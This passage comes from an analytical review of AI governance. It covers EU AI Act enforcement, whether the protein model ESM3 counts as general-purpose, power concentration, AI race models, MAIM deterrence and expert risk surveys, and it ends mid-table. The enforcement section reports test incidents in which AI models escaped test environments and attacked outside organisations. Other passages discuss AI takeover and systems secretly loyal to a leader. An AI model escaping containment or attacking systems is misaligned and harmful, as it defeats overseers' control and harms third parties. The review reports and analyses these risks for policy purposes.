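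These positions are closer than they look. The chairs were interpreting the law as it stood, and Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers might sensibly limit the heaviest duties to a few companies. A full assessment would be a heavy burden for a start-up, and regulators have limited staff. Hacker and colleagues want the Act to state that this is a practical choice, instead of implying that other models cannot pose systemic risks. That seems right, but even with the clearer definition, someone would still have to watch for failures among ordinary models, and the Code does not assign that job to anyone.

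### ESM3 and the meaning of "general-purpose"

A model can also fall outside these duties because it is too specialised. ESM3 is a family of AI models that design proteins. A user can specify any part of a protein's sequence of building blocks, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and the models can fill in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue that ESM3's developers should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but conclude that the current rules probably don't require this.

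They divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. This is weak evidence of danger, because the ratings are subjective, no experiment has validated them, and the authors acknowledge that the seven steps greatly simplify obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Their legal argument doesn't depend on knowing how dangerous ESM3 is, because the purpose of an assessment would be to find out.

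It is unclear whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose. It can predict structures, annotate functions and design new proteins, but only within biology, and the Act does not specify whether that range is wide enough. Recital 98 supports including it, since it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters.

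The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 falls outside the definition of general-purpose AI. Under their rough test, a model must both pass 10^23 operations and be able to generate language, images or video. The Commission's reasoning is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across an unusually wide range of tasks. ESM3 does not read or write human language. The guidelines also list models of chess, weather and physical systems as examples that fall outside the definition.

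Qureshi and colleagues believe that even the smallest version of ESM3 passes the compute part of the test, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but this looks like a mistake. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, so one pass through the 771 billion tokens they report would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. Reaching the published figure would take about 165 passes. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need only two or three, so the figure is probably for that version.

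Anyone can download the smallest version, which probably fails both parts of the Commission's test. The larger versions probably come closer to passing, but they are available only through a service with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest several ways to fix the problem. The Commission could designate ESM3 under a broad reading of the Act, which they consider the easiest short-term option, or revise its non-binding guidelines. Lawmakers could instead amend the Act so that a specialised model can count as systemically risky, or use other laws, such as export controls on biological software.

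Reading "general-purpose" broadly enough to include ESM3 would be a stretch, since most people would call it a specialist tool. Such a definition might also include many harmless scientific models. Amending the Act would take longer, but it would correct the mistaken assumption that only a versatile model can pose a large-scale risk. A model with expertise in one dangerous subject may be a bigger threat than one with shallow knowledge of many subjects.

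### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in sales could be fined up to €300 million. AI Frontiers questioned whether such fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

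A few weeks earlier, in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

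The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

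The Commission then toughened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. It had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

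The Commission later asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

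Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Code partly supports that view, because signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so a court may eventually have to decide.

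Staffing is another constraint. The Code's chairs had supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. In July 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers point out that the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results, which would take many more specialists.

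### Other laws and company policies

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is official guidance with no penalties of its own.

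Developers have also written their own policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They revise these often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Law or policy | Power concentration | Security threats | Weapons amplification | Numerical threshold of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | An example to consider | Cyber offence | CBRN attacks and accidents | None |
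| California, SB 53, September 2025 | Not covered | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not covered | Serious crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | Creation or use of CBRN weapons | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
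| China, Framework 2.0, September 2025 | No separate category | Cyberattacks | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | None |
| Anthropic, version 3, February 2026 | No threshold | No separate cyber threshold | Chemical and biological weapons | None |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | No threshold | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical weapons; nuclear and radiological only as a research area | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
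| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | No threshold | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | None |

A chemical attack that killed 300 people would be well above both states' thresholds but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI could still require safeguards for a model that could help with such an attack, because its figure determines which kinds of danger it tracks, while separate capability thresholds determine when it must add safeguards. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

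Legislators can easily understand a death toll, but nobody can measure it before a model is released. Developers can test the model's capabilities, but then someone must estimate how many deaths those capabilities might lead to. The EU Code requires that estimate, at least in words. AI Frontiers observed in 2025 that companies typically skipped it and only compared test results with their thresholds.

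Coverage depends on a definition's wording as well as its numerical thresholds. California's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that shut down a neighbouring country's power grid might not qualify if a government's hackers closely directed the model, no matter how many people died. The EU's cyber offence category includes help for human attackers, so it would cover a model that enabled such an attack.

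None of these documents sets a threshold for power concentration. A law about it would probably need to measure something like market share, control of computing power or a government's dependence on one supplier, rather than a model's abilities. Competition law already uses market share, but it was designed to protect markets, and a company or government could gain dangerous political power without breaking it.

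## Theoretical arguments about power and arms races

The case for worrying about power concentration is mostly theoretical, because nobody has yet used AI to take over a country. The main argument is that AI could free rulers and companies from depending on other people. Separate theories about races between AI developers are an attempt to explain why developers might neglect safety even if they would all prefer to be careful.

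### Why AI might weaken a check on power

In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters with AI-controlled forces might not have had this problem. The general argument goes as follows:

1. Rulers and firms have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and workers.
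2. These people can refuse orders, strike or leave, so rulers and firms have to take some account of their interests.
3. AI could replace much of this cooperation, and the AI systems might obey whoever controls them.
4. A check on the power of rulers and firms would then weaken.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that dependence on other people restrains the powerful. States need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, which helps explain why many extended political rights and paid for schools. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police.

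The most useful evidence comes from "rentier states", which rely largely on oil revenue or similar income. Such governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, other governments might also become less responsive to their citizens.

The analogy with oil states is imperfect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped to create them. But oil states still need human soldiers and police officers. AI could eventually remove that need too, which would be unprecedented.

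### Sudden seizure and slow drift

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) apply the argument to sudden seizures of power. They focus on AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as military research, strategy and cyber operations. They think the danger is greatest when AI systems in the army or government are personally loyal to a leader, when someone has hidden such a loyalty in a system that others think is neutral, or when a few people have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's.

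*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by AI itself. Making AI more obedient would not solve the problem of human takeover, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants would be very useful to an owner who wants to overthrow a government.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process, in which people lose power without anyone plotting to take it. A bank might let AI make its lending decisions because its competitors do, and a ministry might let AI draft its regulations because the drafts are good and cheap. Each choice is sensible, but people gradually lose their bargaining power and their understanding of how decisions are made. They may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them even more attractive.

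In the extreme version, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and power has passed to AI systems that no human directs. This falls outside Uuk and colleagues' definition of power concentration, which requires someone to own or control the AI. The earlier stages fit it, because the AI's owners gain influence while everyone else loses it.

A government already has police and an army, but voters and courts can restrain it. A company has neither an army nor the right to tax, so it would usually have to gain political power through a government.

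| | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure | A president who loses an election stays in office with the help of AI-run security forces | A developer's leaders use systems that are secretly loyal to them to take control of a state |
| Slow drift | A state funded by AI profits pays less and less attention to its citizens | A state becomes so dependent on one supplier that it no longer dares to regulate it |

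Evidence for one of these cells is not necessarily evidence for the others. For instance, a company's growing market share is weak evidence about whether soldiers would obey an illegal order.

### The economic route

The slow drift towards corporate power depends heavily on economies of scale. A company pays for training a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, that comes to $100 per customer for a company with 10 million customers and $10 for one with 100 million. The larger company can charge less or spend the difference on more chips. Running the model costs extra for every customer, so the real advantage is smaller than in this example.

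Profits from one AI model can pay for the next, which attracts more customers. AI may also speed up the research behind new models. MacAskill estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effective compute behind the best models has been growing about 30-fold a year. The second figure includes better algorithms and improvements after training as well as extra hardware. If AI could do most research, the company with the most computing power might be able to widen its lead.

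Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI concentrates power partly because information is so cheap to copy that competition pushes its price towards zero. A journalist who uncovers a story may earn little from it once AI can summarise it for everyone, while a company with enough capital can combine millions of such contributions into a product. They call the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, hold most of the financial, informational and market power. They propose that people who produce information bargain collectively with AI companies.

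AI agents could also substitute for employees, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as "turning capital into labor". A company could add a thousand AI agents just by buying or renting chips, instead of having to recruit, pay and retain a thousand more engineers.

Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. At that share, workers in an economy that produces $100 would get $60 and owners would get $40. If AI quadrupled output but cut the workers' share to 20%, workers would get $80 and owners $320. Workers would be a third richer, but owners would go from earning less than workers to earning four times as much. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

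### How well the premises hold up

AI gives one group power over others only if the others lack good AI of their own. Several companies compete at the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind. A would-be dictator's opponents might therefore have almost equally good tools.

This objection is weaker than it looks. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, a three-month lead means having about 2.3 times as much of it, and a six-month lead about 5.5 times. That advantage might matter little for writing software but could matter in a conflict. Vincent and colleagues also point out that using or profiting from an open model can depend on access to capital. A newspaper and a government might run the same model, but the government could run millions more copies. A government that already controls the police also doesn't need a better model than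 its opponents.

Another objection is that organisations change slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change. An army that took ten years to trust AI with routine logistics would not quickly give it control of weapons. In the meantime, soldiers could still refuse orders and legislators would have time to react.

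Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition puts slow adopters at a disadvantage, since firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business and states may fear falling behind their rivals. This seems plausible for trading firms, but much less so for courts and schools, which rarely close. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect the drift to be slow. It offers less protection against coups, because a leader would need AI in only a few institutions and could order them to adopt it.

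Most of the gradual scenarios also leave out opposition to AI. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Workers who lose their jobs might strike, vote for restrictions on AI or refuse to use it, and responses might vary by country. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

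People have often resisted new technologies, and *Gradual Disempowerment* probably underestimates how much they would resist AI. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that the economy, the state and culture cannot be relied on to keep one another in check because influence in one can be used to gain influence in the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.

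They also argue that a remedy in one area can add to the problems in another. Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would solve much of the economic problem, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. How serious this is would depend heavily on the strength of the country's courts and elections.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a check would weaken. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) maintain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own argument. People who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the ability to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. If a catastrophe required three further steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, its probability would be 12.5%.

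Defenders of the power argument can answer that the later steps are unusually likely here, because the people who would normally reverse a mistake are the ones losing power. This is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not establish how likely any step is. Harm also does not have to be permanent to be a systemic risk. Ten years of AI-assisted repression in one large country would be a society-wide disaster, even if democracy eventually returned.

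### A model of an AI race

Theories of power concentration mostly concern what happens after someone gets far ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a mathematical model of how developers behave while they are still competing. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
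- *µ* sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is high, teams gain little by neglecting safety.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so taking precautions slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

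In one example, two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1) compete without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its AI works 90% of the time, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54.

The other team has the same temptation, so both keep cutting safety. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the added risk from a small further cut would cancel the benefit of the extra speed. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

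For any number of teams without information, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability (private information) and teams that know everyone's (public information). When *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
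|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer in this model. Having more teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when information is private. If *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

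Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability. Suppose everyone knows that one team has a capability of 0.8 and its bitter rival has 0.5. If the leader chooses complete safety, the rival can overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. The leader must cut its own safety to 0.3 before the rival can no longer overtake it, even by taking no precautions. The better team then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, the leader could stop at 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%.

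In some of these cases, however, private information is more dangerous than public information. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

These results depend on several assumptions. The most important is that the first team to finish gets everything, so a team that finishes a month later with a safer product gets nothing. Another is that safety work always slows a team down. In practice, customers may avoid an unreliable AI system, and some safety work makes a system more useful. The theoretical model also assumes no regulator, no binding agreements and no second chance to correct an error.

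Nobody has measured *e* or *µ* for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful because it shows that a race can be dangerous even when every team dislikes disasters and acts rationally. It also suggests enmity as a target for intervention, since governments and companies can influence it more easily than they can change the technology.

### Does racing pay?

Advocates of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the best humans at all cognitive tasks, usually accept that a race is risky but think losing it would be worse. In 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

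Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this view as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives each country a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

They think these payoffs are wrong because racing would make several catastrophes more likely for the racer too, including loss of control over AI and a preventive attack by a frightened rival. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Suppose these considerations lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country would then do best to hold back if it expected its rival to hold back, and to race only if it expected its rival to race. Trust, inspections and agreements could change the outcome, whereas in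 a prisoner's dilemma they would have to overcome a constant temptation to cheat.

Whether governments race depends largely on what their leaders believe. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated will still see a payoff of 4, even if the true figure is 2.5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a good case that racing is a mistake, but governments could still make that mistake.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

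Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build AI that could dominate them, and would carry out the threat if necessary. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to bid for dominance. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to US efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. This comparison is not very reassuring, because the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

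Hendrycks and colleagues think a race would by default lead states to threaten each other with sabotage, and that states should try to make this situation more stable. They want rivals to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable, agree on ways to verify what is happening and respond to violations in steps, so that a misunderstanding would not immediately lead to war.

Jason Ross Arnold mainly objects, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), that states cannot reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that needed comparatively little computing power. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid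 for dominance and attack a harmless cloud computing project. If each side also fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* raises the related problem that it is unclear which stage of AI development should trigger sabotage and whether anyone could detect that stage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one trigger. They add that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. For example, the US has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a military response. However, a state might not notice that a rival's AI had started to run its own research, whereas both sides would notice a blackout.

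The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. If success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and sabotage works 80% of the time, the project's expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, compared with zero for stopping. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter the state, unless it brought other penalties. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would, such as the cost of protecting the project and the danger of further escalation. They also think that slowing a determined rival would be useful even if the rival did not give up.

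Another criticism is that no state may get far enough ahead to be worth sabotaging. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the US and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one. Rivals would have little time to react if this happened within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years.

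Hendrycks and Khoja are right that many of these dangers come from the race and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. It is less clear that openly preparing for sabotage would reduce them. For it to do so, states would have to trust their intelligence about a rival's progress when the rival had most reason to hide it.

### Fewer racers or less concentrated power

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less pressure to neglect safety. The argument about power favors keeping teams separate. If there were only one developer, it would have nobody to race, but customers, employees and governments would have no competitor to turn to.

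MacAskill wants data centres and the supply of chips to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to have access to the best AI. This would make it harder for anyone to seize power, but it might also leave more developers in the race. Giving more people access to one developer's model avoids part of this problem, since users do not need to train rival models, but the developer would still control the model and could withdraw access.

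A national AI project would stop a country's own companies from racing one another, but it would also give the government control of their combined abilities and give foreign governments more reason to feel threatened. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a bid for an AI monopoly partly because they expect rivals to respond with sabotage.

The race model can represent this problem, because enmity measures how much each team would mind a rival's victory. With no information and *µ* = 1, merging five teams into two lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to zero if enmity stays at 0.5, but only to 50% if the mergers produce two hostile national projects and enmity rises to 1. With public information, the same mergers and rise in enmity leave the chance almost unchanged at about 67%. Keeping all five teams and reducing enmity to 0.2 would instead lower it to zero with no information and 39% with public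 information.

Reducing enmity that far would require rivals to believe that the winner would share the benefits and could not use its AI to dominate them. Inspections and joint projects with divided control might help, but both depend on cooperation between governments that currently distrust each other.

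## Expert surveys and forecasts

Theories of races and power concentration explain how harm could occur, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to turn them into probabilities. Researchers have therefore asked experts and skilled forecasters for estimates. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from about 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. Much of this gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe, and some probably comes from differences in who answered.

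### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for senior or famous participants to sway the rest. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

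The study covered the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, but experts rated the severity of only those they claimed to know about. The number who claimed this knowledge was 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 80 for power centralisation and 68 for competitive dynamics.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points that experts gave to the catastrophic level.

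Experts did this for two scenarios, both running to September 2030. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
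|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | Not among the five highest |

The confidence intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts, but they don't measure whether the experts are right. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three risks means little.

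An average can also hide disagreement. If eight out of ten experts said 5% and the other two said 85%, the average would be 21%, even though most of them thought a catastrophe was unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including power centralisation.

All the experts, whatever their specialism, picked their three top concerns. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second, so the worry about power is not confined to people who study it.

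Mitigations cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, for weapons and cyberattacks by 43%, and for power centralisation by 39%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief, so experts may have pictured anything from a few extra tests to international inspections.

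Because the categories overlap, adding these probabilities would count some disasters twice. The three business-as-usual figures sum to 55.6%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 46% if the risks were independent, and could be as low as 21% if the experts were mostly imagining the same disasters. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

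### What counted as a catastrophe

A risk could reach the top level through any of ten kinds of harm, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, several countries without electricity, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". These outcomes vary widely in severity. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

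The financial threshold probably matters most for cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year, but even the new threshold may be too low. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report on its regular survey of AI experts and forecasters. Five such years would total more than $100 billion, though AI did not cause all of those losses. The published scale doesn't specify whether a loss has to come from a single event, so an expert who expected AI to make ordinary cybercrime somewhat worse could have put many points on "catastrophic" without imagining a disaster.

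Forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete or collaborate to predict future events, have used a far stricter definition of catastrophe. It typically requires the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years, and financial damage does not count. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The lowest estimate came from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, in a 2022 tournament described in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

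Forecasts depend on how harm is defined. This is clearest when the same people forecast both larger and smaller harms, as they did for the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if it progresses slowly, and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The corresponding figures for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. But the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

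Different definitions explain only part of the gap, and the Delphi experts were probably also more pessimistic to begin with. The experts in the 2026 survey gave at most a 25% chance of this smaller event by 2031, from any AI-related cause. (If they were assuming that such an event would happen eventually, the overall chance would be closer to 16%.) The Delphi experts gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their definition set the same financial threshold and a much higher one for deaths.

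### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people found through a database of experts and colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those who gave their region, 79% were from North America or Europe, and only nine people said they worked at a frontier AI company.

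People who choose to study a danger and volunteer to answer questions about it are likely to be more worried than average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example from an event at Harvard. Before it began, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a very similar question was 5%. AI had advanced considerably between the two surveys, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

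People may study weapons risks because they have good reasons to worry, so self-selection does not make the Delphi experts' estimates wrong. But it makes the comparisons between risks more useful than the absolute figures. If everyone on a panel is too pessimistic by a similar amount, the panel may still be right that power centralisation is harder to reduce than competitive dynamics. The comparisons are still imperfect because a partly different group rated each risk.

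### Safeguards that experts favoured in 2024

The Delphi study left open which safeguards would work. An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts about 27 measures while the EU was still drafting its Code of Practice. They rated each measure separately for four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful discrimination. For each measure, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed that it would work, across the four risks.

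| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Outside checks on how companies test their models | 63% | 83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Risk committees and similar company structures | 59% | 79% |
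| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 51% | 84% |

Each expert also picked ten measures to combine, and almost two-thirds included independent audits. Some warned that audits might miss complex or long-term risks, and that a company assessing its own model has an interest in deploying it.

These ratings are more optimistic than they look, because Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Only 8% of participants worked in industry, so the sample included few people who would have to implement the measures. Power concentration and arms races were not among the four risks, so the survey provides little evidence about either.

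### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Asking about one specific event avoids much of the vagueness of "catastrophe". In 2025, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and for several safeguards. The median expert's answers included these:

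| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
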